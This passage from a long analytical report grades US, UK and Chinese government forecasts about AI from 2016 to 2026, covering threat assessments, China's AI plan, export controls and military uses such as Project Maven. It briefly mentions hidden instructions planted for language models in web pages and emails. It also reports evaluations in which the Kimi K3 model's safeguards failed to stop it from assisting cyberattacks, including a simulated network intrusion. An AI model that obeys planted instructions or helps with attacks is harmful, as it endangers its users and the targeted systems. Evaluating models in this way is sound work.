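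The three groups also advised the commission not to put much confidence in forecasts. They noted that most analysts had failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union and that AI had gone through repeated booms and busts. They wanted institutions that could adapt, and suggested that officials revise their guidance on AI at least twice a year. The commissioners were more confident in the January draft of their final report, 22 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise" and that people could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing its full effect on national security.

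### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit, in 2021 to continue the commission's work. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its chief executive, and Work joined its board of advisers. Moore co-chaired SCSP's task force on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The task force's report therefore shows how some people from the commission changed their minds after ChatGPT's release.

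SCSP's *Generative AI*, published in 2023, differed a good deal from the commission's report. It called language models "a step change" and a fundamentally different path for the technology. The first paragraph of its executive summary said that generative AI might be a significant step towards AGI, which the commission's executive summary had not mentioned. It warned that AGI was coming into view, partly because a Microsoft paper claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. It also listed different technical weaknesses. The commission had worried about narrow systems and labelled data, while SCSP's staff worried about models that make up facts, a shortage of fresh text to train on, and the cost of chips and electricity.

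The new forecasts were more specific about technology. SCSP expected the transformer and increases in computing power to remain a main source of progress. That has been right so far, although companies have added other training methods. SCSP also expected groups of AI systems to work together toward a goal, which is now common in programming and research. Its broadest forecast, that "extremely powerful and strategic capabilities" could arrive within five years, is too vague to grade.

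As the 2024 elections approached, SCSP called disinformation the most immediate threat. Fabricated recordings and images circulated that year, but there is little evidence that they decided a national election. Some platforms and officials had prepared for them, which may have limited their effect, so the warning gets no grade.

The staff wrote their report with help from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, so they had some experience of what the models could do. They urged Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, to start using the technology for planning and operations. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, in December 2025.

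### The arms-race objection

Critics also objected to the commission's view of AI as a contest. Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans should "embrace the AI competition" and that the country had to win its competition with China. The three AI-risk organizations had warned in 2020 that great-power competition could not be the only concern. They feared that military and political pressure would lead officials to deploy AI before it was safe, and that automated systems reacting to each other could start a "flash war" before anyone could intervene. They added that a rival's AI is harder to assess than its tanks or ships, so governments can easily overestimate the threat and expand their own programs in response.

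A forecast can contribute to that problem. If American officials forecast that China may soon take the lead, Chinese officials can cite the forecast when they ask for more money, and their spending then makes it look correct. There is no evidence that the commission's report had this effect, and China had adopted a plan in 2017, before the commission existed, to lead the world in AI. But the commissioners paid less attention to this possibility than the three groups had asked them to.

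The commissioners did address some of the danger. In the January draft they wanted the government to act quickly but not rush, because it would lose the public's trust if a rushed system failed. In the final report they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they thought neither feasible nor in America's interest, and VentureBeat reported that they expected Russia and China to ignore one. They recommended international standards for such weapons instead, and talks with competitors about how AI might affect a crisis. SCSP went further in 2023 and made avoiding a destabilizing arms race one of its two objectives, though the other was for the United States and its allies to lead.

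The commission and its critics largely agreed on nuclear weapons. The three organizations had asked for human oversight of any AI with control over these weapons. The commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only people could authorize a nuclear strike and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was not part of that agreement.

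## Intelligence assessments of AI, 2016 to 2026

The commissioners of NSCAI were appointed to recommend policy to Congress. American intelligence analysts are supposed to describe what is likely to happen without recommending policy, so their forecasts should be easier to separate from requests for money. They have published forecasts about AI in two series. One is a yearly threat assessment, which looks mainly at the next twelve months. The other is *Global Trends*, which looked about twenty years ahead until 2025, when the government abolished the office that wrote it.

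### The yearly threat assessment

Every year the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 U.S. intelligence agencies, gives Congress an unclassified report on threats to the United States.

| Assessment | Where AI appears | Generative or general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | A paragraph of its own under "Cyber and Technology" | "General AI" is "perhaps still decades away" |
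| January 2019 | A paragraph on AI and autonomy; deepfakes under election interference | Deepfakes, but not the term "generative AI" |
| April 2021 | Lists of emerging technologies | Neither, in the technology section |
| February 2023 | Paired with biotechnology as a field moving faster than governments can set rules | Neither |
| Early 2024 | A general trend, with effects on weapons, surveillance and propaganda | First mention of generative AI, as a tool of repression |
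| March 2025 | Mainly the accounts of Russia and China | Russian deepfakes |
| March 2026 | A section of its own, beside quantum computing | Generative AI as the source of global interest; humans must keep control of the machines |

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in the 2026 US assessment than in those of the two previous years. Attention to AI had fallen earlier in the decade, however. AI had its own paragraph on the first page of the 2016 assessment. In 2021, almost a year after GPT-3, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2021) named AI in the technology section only alongside fields such as biotechnology, computing and manufacturing.

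The Senate Intelligence Committee printed the 2016 assessment in its hearing record. The assessment's forecast for general AI came eight months before the White House committee wrote "at least decades". The forecast is too vague to grade, because "perhaps" would also have covered an arrival in 2020. The analysts listed possible effects of wider AI use, including accidents, unemployment and better foreign weapons, also without dates. They were more definite about virtual and augmented reality, writing that adoption would probably accelerate in 2016. That was right, since three major headsets went on sale that year.

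The 2016 Worldwide Threat Assessment was at its best on AI when it warned that people could disrupt or deceive AI systems in ways that might be hard to anticipate or quickly understand. This was right, and it matters more now because attackers can hide instructions to a language model in an ordinary web page or email.

In 2019 the analysts expected a global race to speed up work on "highly capable, application-specific AI systems", as quoted in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The race did produce such systems, but OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two weeks after the forecast, and the most important systems of the following years were general-purpose. The analysts also expected the innovations behind military and economic strength to come increasingly from outside the United States. For language models this was mostly wrong,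 at least in the first few years, when American companies built nearly all the leading ones.

US intelligence agencies did better on deepfakes. In 2019 they wrote that rivals would probably try to use false images, audio and video in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. In 2020 Facebook removed a Russian campaign that used computer-generated faces for its invented journalists. Convincing fake video took longer to spread, but the forecast is graded as right.

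The 2024 assessment contains a rare forecast with both a probability and a rough time frame. It said that "during the next several years" governments were "likely" to exploit intrusive technologies, including generative AI, for transnational repression, which means intimidating or spying on critics who live abroad. Defense One considers the trend well underway, but most of its evidence is about disinformation, which is a different activity. A better example came in February 2025, when OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. On that evidence the forecast was right, though one case does not show how common the practice is.

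### What the 2026 assessment left out

Director Tulsi Gabbard released the latest assessment, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Its AI section, about a page long, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and reports that armed forces have used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. The section urges careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment. It does not mention AGI, and the only date it gives, 2030, is China's target for leading the world in AI.

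The analysts wrote that AI "has the potential" to influence cyber operations, when it was already doing so. Their section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI at all. Yet Gabbard told senators the same day that hackers had used an AI tool the previous August in a data-extortion operation against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions.

Defense One also noted that neither the assessment nor the hearing included anything meaningful about AI in disinformation or election interference. This had been a major subject in 2024, when CIA director William Burns told Congress that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire attacks by individuals, and a State Department official warned that generative AI would make election interference cheaper. The threat remained in 2026, but the Trump administration had closed or cut several of the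 government's programs against disinformation. How often a danger appears in these documents therefore reflects political priorities as well as the danger itself.

Intelligence analysts are not allowed to recommend policies, but their director has to defend a budget. In *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, the security writer Schneier (2016) described that year's assessment as the director's chance to shape debate, set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests.

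Outside critics disagreed about the 2026 edition. The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats in general but complained that it hedged on specific operations already in progress. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) called such complaints almost an annual ritual, since somebody always finds the public text too vague or too cautious.

### Making a sentence gradable

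Some of the vagueness is unavoidable. Schneier noted that the public version in 2016 was a summary of a much longer secret document, and in 2026 the analysts offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. The secret versions may contain forecasts that gave dates for AI developments and turned out very well or very badly. The yearly assessments also have a short range. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) and the 2026 edition both state that they concentrate on threats during the next year.

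Secrecy and short time horizons can't explain everything, however, because the same analysts publish precise forecasts about weapons. In 2026 they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities. Analysts may also know less about the most advanced AI because it comes largely from private American companies, whereas foreign missile programs are a traditional target for spies.

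Unlike the missile projection, this sentence from the AI section is almost impossible to prove wrong: "AI's growing impact on all industries and domains will increase during the coming years." "Impact" might mean sales, job losses or deaths in battle, and "the coming years" has no end date. A gradable version would need a narrower subject. For example, analysts could have written that by the end of 2028 the armed forces of at least ten countries would have used AI to suggest targets in combat, and given the current number for comparison. They would also have had to say what counts as evidence, such as a government's admission or software recovered from a captured weapon, because outsiders can't check a secret tally.

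Finally, the AI section of the 2026 assessment gives no probabilities, though they would have been easy to add. Since 2015, American analysts have had a standard scale on which "likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. The rest of the assessment uses these terms constantly, but the AI section never does. If the AI sections used them each year, a grader could collect the claims marked "likely" over several years and check whether about two-thirds of them came true.

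### Global Trends 2035 and 2040

The National Intelligence Council published its long-range forecasts in *Global Trends*, a series it began in 1997 and updated every four or five years. The January 2017 edition, *Paradox of Progress*, forecast trends to 2035, and the March 2021 edition, *A More Contested World*, forecast them to 2040.

| Subject | 2017 edition, to 2035 | 2021 edition, to 2040 | Grade |
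|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI and automation threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust | AI will benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040 | Both too vague |
| Jobs | Workers may lose their jobs, and poor countries may lose their usual route to development | Automation could eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs and radically change about a third in 15 to 20 years | Both too vague, since they state only what may happen |
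| War | Robots, cyberattacks and long-range precision weapons will strike infrastructure from afar more often | Weapons will become more autonomous | 2017: right; 2021: right so far |
| AGI | No date | A future system that may match or exceed human understanding; no date | Nothing to grade |

The 2017 forecast about infrastructure was the best of these. Since 2022 Russia has sent thousands of long-range drones against Ukraine's cities and power grid, and Ukraine has used its own against Russian oil refineries. Many of these drones follow a preprogrammed route, so the forecast was right about robots, but the attacks provide little evidence about AI.

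The council's analysts shared the White House economists' assumptions about jobs. In 2017 they feared that robots would take factory jobs before poor countries could move farm workers into them, which is how such countries have usually grown richer. So far, language models have affected office work more than factory work. In 2021 the analysts took their numbers from outside studies, and their 9 percent figure matches the OECD estimate that the White House had used five years earlier. They also listed driving a car and diagnosing a disease as tasks that machines already did or might be able to do within a decade. They have been right about driving in several cities, where driverless taxis now operate, and almost half of that decade is left.

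Both editions ended in scenarios, three in 2017 and five in 2021, without probabilities, as in the 2008 study of six technologies. The omission matters most for AGI, because an event with even a 10 percent chance of happening by 2040 could outweigh most of the trends in a twenty-year outlook. The council's analysts knew enough about AGI to define it, but officials would have learned more from even a very uncertain estimate of its probability.

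### The end of Global Trends

On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganization, ODNI 2.0, that was to shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of that fiscal year (ODNI, 2025). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the staff had already fallen from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,500, and would fall to about 1,300. The units she abolished included the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*.

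A draft of the edition due that year already existed. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said that Gabbard's team had reviewed it and found that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda, one that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The *Fact Sheet* gave no examples and did not point to any earlier forecast in the series' 28-year record that had failed. Analysts are supposed to report unwelcome trends, so conflict with a president's priorities is not evidence of bad analysis.

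Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relayed another explanation, which former officials gave to the *New York Times*. They thought the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, defended the series' record, arguing that earlier editions had foreseen the possibility of global pandemics and rising migration. His list, like all lists of this kind, leaves out the forecasts that failed. But without the draft, nobody outside the government can judge whether its analysis was poor.

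The previous edition came out 20 months before ChatGPT, so American intelligence agencies have never published a twenty-year outlook that accounts for the success of language models. The yearly assessment is a poor substitute because it concentrates on the next twelve months. Gabbard also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". IARPA had paid for some of the best-known research on forecasting, including tournaments in the early 2010s in which volunteers competed to predict world events.

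### Britain's Global Strategic Trends

Britain kept its equivalent, *Global Strategic Trends*. It comes from a Ministry of Defence think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, so it is a military foresight study, not an intelligence assessment. The sixth edition, published in October 2018, looked to 2050 and treated AI mainly as part of automation, which could disrupt employment and speed up decisions in war. The seventh, published in September 2024, looks to 2055 and lists technological advances and connectivity as one of six drivers of global change. By 2024 generative AI was in wide use, and the centre's staff also had to consider the possibility of AGI.

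Neither edition can be graded on AI, because the end dates are decades away and the ministry presents the trends as an aid to planning rather than as predictions. Their advantage over the American series is continuity. The same office wrote about AI shortly before GPT-2 and again after ChatGPT, so readers can see which of its assumptions changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published AI judgments that are much easier to check, because they come with probabilities and look only a few years ahead.

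## Forecasts of Chinese AI progress, 2016 to 2026

China's target of leading the world in AI by 2030, which the 2026 American threat assessment cites, comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan on 20 July 2017. American officials have repeated the 2030 target ever since, but have rarely said whether they expect China to meet it.

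### China's plan and its results

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, gives the plan's goals in three steps. Each step has a monetary target for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for the related industries that AI was supposed to drive.

| Date | Technology | Core and related industries | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
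| 2020 | In step with advanced levels abroad | Over 150 billion and 1 trillion yuan | Estimates of the core industry in 2020 ran from about 150 to 300 billion yuan | Right on the core industry; technology too vague |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion and 5 trillion yuan | Core industry officially above 1.2 trillion yuan; Chinese models among the best that anyone can download | Right on the core industry and on "some technologies" |
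| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion and 10 trillion yuan | Core-industry sum passed in 2025; American models still lead | Still open |

By official figures, China easily beat its targets for the size of its core AI industry. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) and the number of AI companies at more than 6,200. The industry's size is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. But China has not also reached its 2030 goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation five years early, so the size of the core industry is a poor measure of the progress it was meant to track.

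Part of the problem is that the plan gave no starting figure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an estimate from a private firm, iiMedia Research, which valued the industry at 15.2 billion yuan that year. Growth from there to 1.2 trillion yuan would be 79-fold, or about 73 percent a year for eight years. Some of that growth is real, but statisticians can also produce growth by counting more companies as AI companies. For 2020, the consultancy iResearch valued the industry at about 150 billion yuan, while a research institute under the industry ministry valued it at about 300 billion.

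"Scale", the word in the official announcements, also seems to mean total sales. If a chipmaker sells a processor to a server company, and the server company sells the server to a cloud provider, the price of the processor is counted twice. Economists avoid this by using value added, which subtracts what each company buys from others. *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025), from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, uses this measure for the wider digital economy, whose core industries contributed 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5 percent of GDP. Comparing the AI figure with that one would be misleading.

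The officials who measure the size of China's AI industry also promote it, and their figures have been imprecise. In mid-December 2025, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported that the ministry's research institute expected more than 1.2 trillion yuan for the year. Twelve days later, Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) gave a lower but compatible minimum of 1 trillion yuan, from a ministry conference. The city of Beijing wants its AI industry to exceed 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*. That would be nearly half of the 1.2 trillion yuan expected nationally for 2025, though the city may count more generously than the ministry.

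The grade for the 2025 target does not change, because even half the official figure would be 600 billion yuan. But the grade is weak evidence of whether the planners understood the technology.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan stated that the country ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in voice and image recognition, but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Chips are still the main weakness in 2026. The plan's research priorities included unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and models built around understanding natural language. These were closer to what happened than most foreign strategies of the time, though the plan also listed swarm intelligence and several other ideas that have mattered much less.

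China also met its goal of having a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on generative AI since August 2023.

### What American officials said about China

American officials were worrying about China before its 2017 AI plan. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (October 2016) charted papers on deep learning by country, based on searches of the Web of Science database for "deep learning" and "deep neural net". The World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016) gives the charts' totals for 2015 as about 350 Chinese articles and about 260 American ones, with China ahead since mid-2013.

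The best-known warning came in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* in March 2021. The annual threat assessments and the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military later repeated the 2030 date.

| Document | Operative words | Kind of claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD, 2016 | The US is "no longer leading the world in publication numbers" | A count of the present | Not a forecast |
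| *Final Report Executive Summary*, 2021 | China could surpass the US "in the next decade if current trends do not change" | Conditional forecast | None, because the trends changed |
| Threat assessment, 2025 | China has a strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030" | A warning about China's intentions | Right about the intention; no forecast of success |
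| Pentagon China reports, early 2020s | By 2030 China's military expects to field "algorithmic warfare" capabilities | A warning based on China's plans | No forecast of success to grade |

None of the four plainly forecasts that China will overtake the United States. The commission came closest, but it wrote only that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead, and it added the condition about trends. Axios reported this under a much firmer headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

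The condition did not hold, because of the chip subsidies and export controls and because American companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Even ignoring the condition, no one could grade the forecast until 2031.

In their cover letter, NSCAI's two leaders made a claim about the present that is easier to check, calling China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The second half was right, since Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition. The first half is harder to judge because "many areas" is vague. Huawei and its partners announced a language model about as large as GPT-3 in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3 itself, but similar size doesn't show that the model was as good.

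The 2025 threat assessment was less confident than it looks. It said that China "almost certainly" had such a strategy, which nobody doubted because the State Council had published it, but gave no odds that the strategy would work. The Pentagon similarly reported the 2030 date as the Chinese military's own expectation. The December 2025 edition of its report did say that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, but this described progress that had already happened.

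### Papers, patents and money

The paper counts were accurate, but officials could learn little from them about who would build the best models. They covered journal articles, while AI researchers mostly present their work at conferences or post it online. OpenAI put its GPT-2 paper on its own website, so a count of journal articles would have missed it. The plan included a second chart, limited to articles cited at least once, to account for quality, but a single citation is weak evidence of that.

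Researchers outside government forecast more carefully. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in 2019, looked at the most-cited papers rather than average citations, arguing that a rising average could simply mean that China was producing more medium-quality papers or fewer bad ones. It forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers that year, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* reported the forecast alongside White House plans to cut science funding, and added that progress in such a broad field is hard to measure.

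Other indicators conflicted. According to Stanford's AI Index, China accounted for about 70 percent of the AI patents granted in 2023, but private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times as high in the United States as in China. Forecasters who relied on patents alone would have concluded that China had already won, and the investment figures alone would not have led them to expect DeepSeek.

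This is because a few companies build the leading models, and their progress depends on how much computing power each can put into one training run and how well its engineers use it. University papers on topics such as recognizing crop diseases raise the publication counts but add nothing to either. After 2020, the companies with the best methods also stopped publishing many of them, so the counts missed their most valuable work. Investment figures are a better measure, but they omit money that a Chinese firm raises internally, as DeepSeek did from its parent, a hedge fund.

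### DeepSeek and the official reaction

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier, R1 worked through a problem step by step before answering. It was also open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

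Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's estimate that training V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $5.6 million. This covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. R1 was cheap, but many reports compared DeepSeek's cost for a single run with American companies' total spending, which was far higher than their own costs for a single run.

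The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to test the leading Chinese models. CAISI's duties also include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it is evaluating competitors of the industry it serves. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, that autumn, found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was more favorable. CAISI called the model the most capable yet from China and saw growing depth in the Chinese industry, though the leading American models were still ahead.

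### Measuring the gap

In its most quoted estimate, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier after testing it in April 2026. CAISI combined the model's results on a set of benchmarks into one score and compared it with the scores of earlier American models. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own report placed the model roughly level with much newer American ones. CAISI used some private tests, which are a good check because companies can't train their models on the questions, though outsiders can't inspect them either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* added that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, whereas the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed it holding fairly steady. The average also hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched the best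 American models in mathematics but did much worse in abstract reasoning, programming and cybersecurity.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a shorter lag on cyber tasks, the only tasks its study covered. The best Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented this as a finding about AI in general.

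Even within cybersecurity, the answer depends on the test. AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was the best open-weight model on attack tasks but far behind the American leaders, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. In a separate exercise, the evaluators gave K3 a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be from almost zero to over 40 percent.

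Private estimates from the second half of 2026 differ just as much.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, for June | Performance of American and Chinese models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| China Daily, October | The top models of each country | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, autumn | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) and Claude Opus 5.5 (American) | 6 to 7 months |
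| Artificial Analysis, November | The top public model of each country | 47 points against 65 |

The Bloomberg figure comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The October figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, which the Chinese government owns. The other three figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

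The percentages are the least useful. The October and November figures use measures that have little to do with each other. A score of 47 is about 28 percent below 65, so comparing the two months' figures would wrongly suggest that China had fallen far behind in a month. On an easy test, every good model scores near the maximum, so the gap shrinks toward zero however much the models differ on harder work. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests.

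Months are a better measure of the gap, but a lag of one month matters more when the technology is moving quickly. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a country that is eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader can. If it doubles every seven months, the same country can handle tasks almost half as long. So if progress speeds up, Chinese companies could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens.

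The apparent gap also depends on when it is measured, because a country looks closest when it has just released a strong model. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, because Meta, SpaceXAI and others had released new models in between. Averaging over a longer period reduces this effect. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

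Two of the comparisons also measure openness as much as nationality. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and American companies have also released open-weight models. None of these tests includes models that companies still use only in-house.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, distillation helps explain how the Chinese companies got so close. The lag would then partly reflect how long copying takes, and a company can't overtake the leader by copying it. Distillation wouldn't explain all of their progress, because DeepSeek has published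 original methods that Western engineers now use.

By these measures, China had not overtaken the United States by late 2026, though it was much closer than one would have expected from private investment. People who favored opposite policies could both cite that result. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took K3's success as a reason not to slow American companies with regulation.

### The export controls as a forecast

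On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The department said the rules would limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build supercomputers. Explaining the thinking behind such measures three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States was once content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

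The policy therefore relied on three forecasts: that China would struggle to buy the chips, that it would struggle to make them, and that its AI would stay further behind as a result.

The first was only partly right. The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but was otherwise close to its best product, and could legally sell it in China until the department tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Smugglers brought in other chips, and Chinese companies rented computing power from data centers elsewhere in Asia.

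The forecast about manufacturing has done better. In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose processor was made in a Chinese factory and was more advanced than the rules were supposed to allow. But Chinese factories remain behind TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and cannot match its output of advanced processors. China Daily (2026) reported the industry ministry's count of 1,590 exaflops of AI computing capacity in 2025, or 1.59 × 10^21 calculations a second. That capacity is spread across many data centers with chips of different makes and ages, and no company can use it all for one model. If one could, it would in theory reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations for a risky model in under two hours.

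The third forecast can't be graded, because Sullivan did not say how large a lead he expected and nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. The best evidence that the controls worked came from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, though he might have wanted the ban repealed, which would have been a reason to exaggerate its effect. On the other hand, the lag that AISI measured on cyber tasks shrank while the controls were in force. The controls also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their software efficient and to buy from Huawei, although the 2017 plan had already called for domestic chips.

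In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had issued the chip export controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and said American investment mattered more. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December the president agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

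The strongest sign that the controls matter came in autumn 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out chips abroad. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that data centers in the region suddenly had spare capacity and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed its releases for lack of chips. The site suggested that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. But Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation in October, and American companies had released much better models in the same weeks. Any of these three changes could widen the gap, and it will take at least another generation of Chinese models to separate their effects.

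## Forecasts of AI in war, 2016 to 2026

Rivalry with China and Russia also motivated the Pentagon's best-known forecast about AI in war, the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical lead that makes up for an enemy's larger numbers. The first was nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second was precision weapons and stealth aircraft. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and later vice chair of NSCAI, proposed AI as the third. In a May 2016 talk, quoted in DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the strategy "basically hypothesizes" that AI and autonomous systems would lead to a new era of people and machines working and fighting together.

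*Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) lists the five areas Work named: learning machines, computers that help people decide, a network connection for everyone in uniform, crewed and uncrewed machines that fight as a team, and networked autonomous weapons. He told JFQ (2017), a military journal, that he wanted faster effects on the battlefield as well as faster decisions. In London in September 2015, he had forecast that small unmanned systems, combined with learning, would be "even more agile, lethal and effective" (Defense News, 2015).

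Work gave no dates for his expectations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, conceded in a summary that nobody necessarily knew where the third offset would end, whereas planners had known where the first two would. The strategy as a whole is therefore too vague to grade. But armies have since used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran for several of the jobs Work had in mind, so his individual expectations can be compared with events.

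### Image analysis and targeting

Project Maven turned part of the strategy into a plan with deadlines. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (26 April 2017), Work set up a team to get usable intelligence out of the military's data more quickly, starting with drone video from the campaign against ISIS. Analysts had millions of hours of video and could not watch it all. The team had people label objects in the footage and trained neural networks on the labels, so that software could flag similar objects in new footage. Work told the team to add the software to existing systems in 90-day sprints.

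Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that summer that his immediate focus was 38 classes of object (Department of Defense, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, 2017).

| Cukor's claim in 2017 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon will field the algorithms by the end of the year | Analysts were using them against ISIS by December | Right |
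| "Eventually" one analyst will do two or perhaps three times as much work | About 20 people reportedly do targeting work that once took 2,000 | Right, if the report is accurate |
| AI will not select targets in combat "any time soon" | By 2026 Maven proposed targets and people approved them | Right for several years, then increasingly doubtful |

The first claim was bold for a department that often takes a decade to field a new system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven started with only six people and that its military users praised the results.

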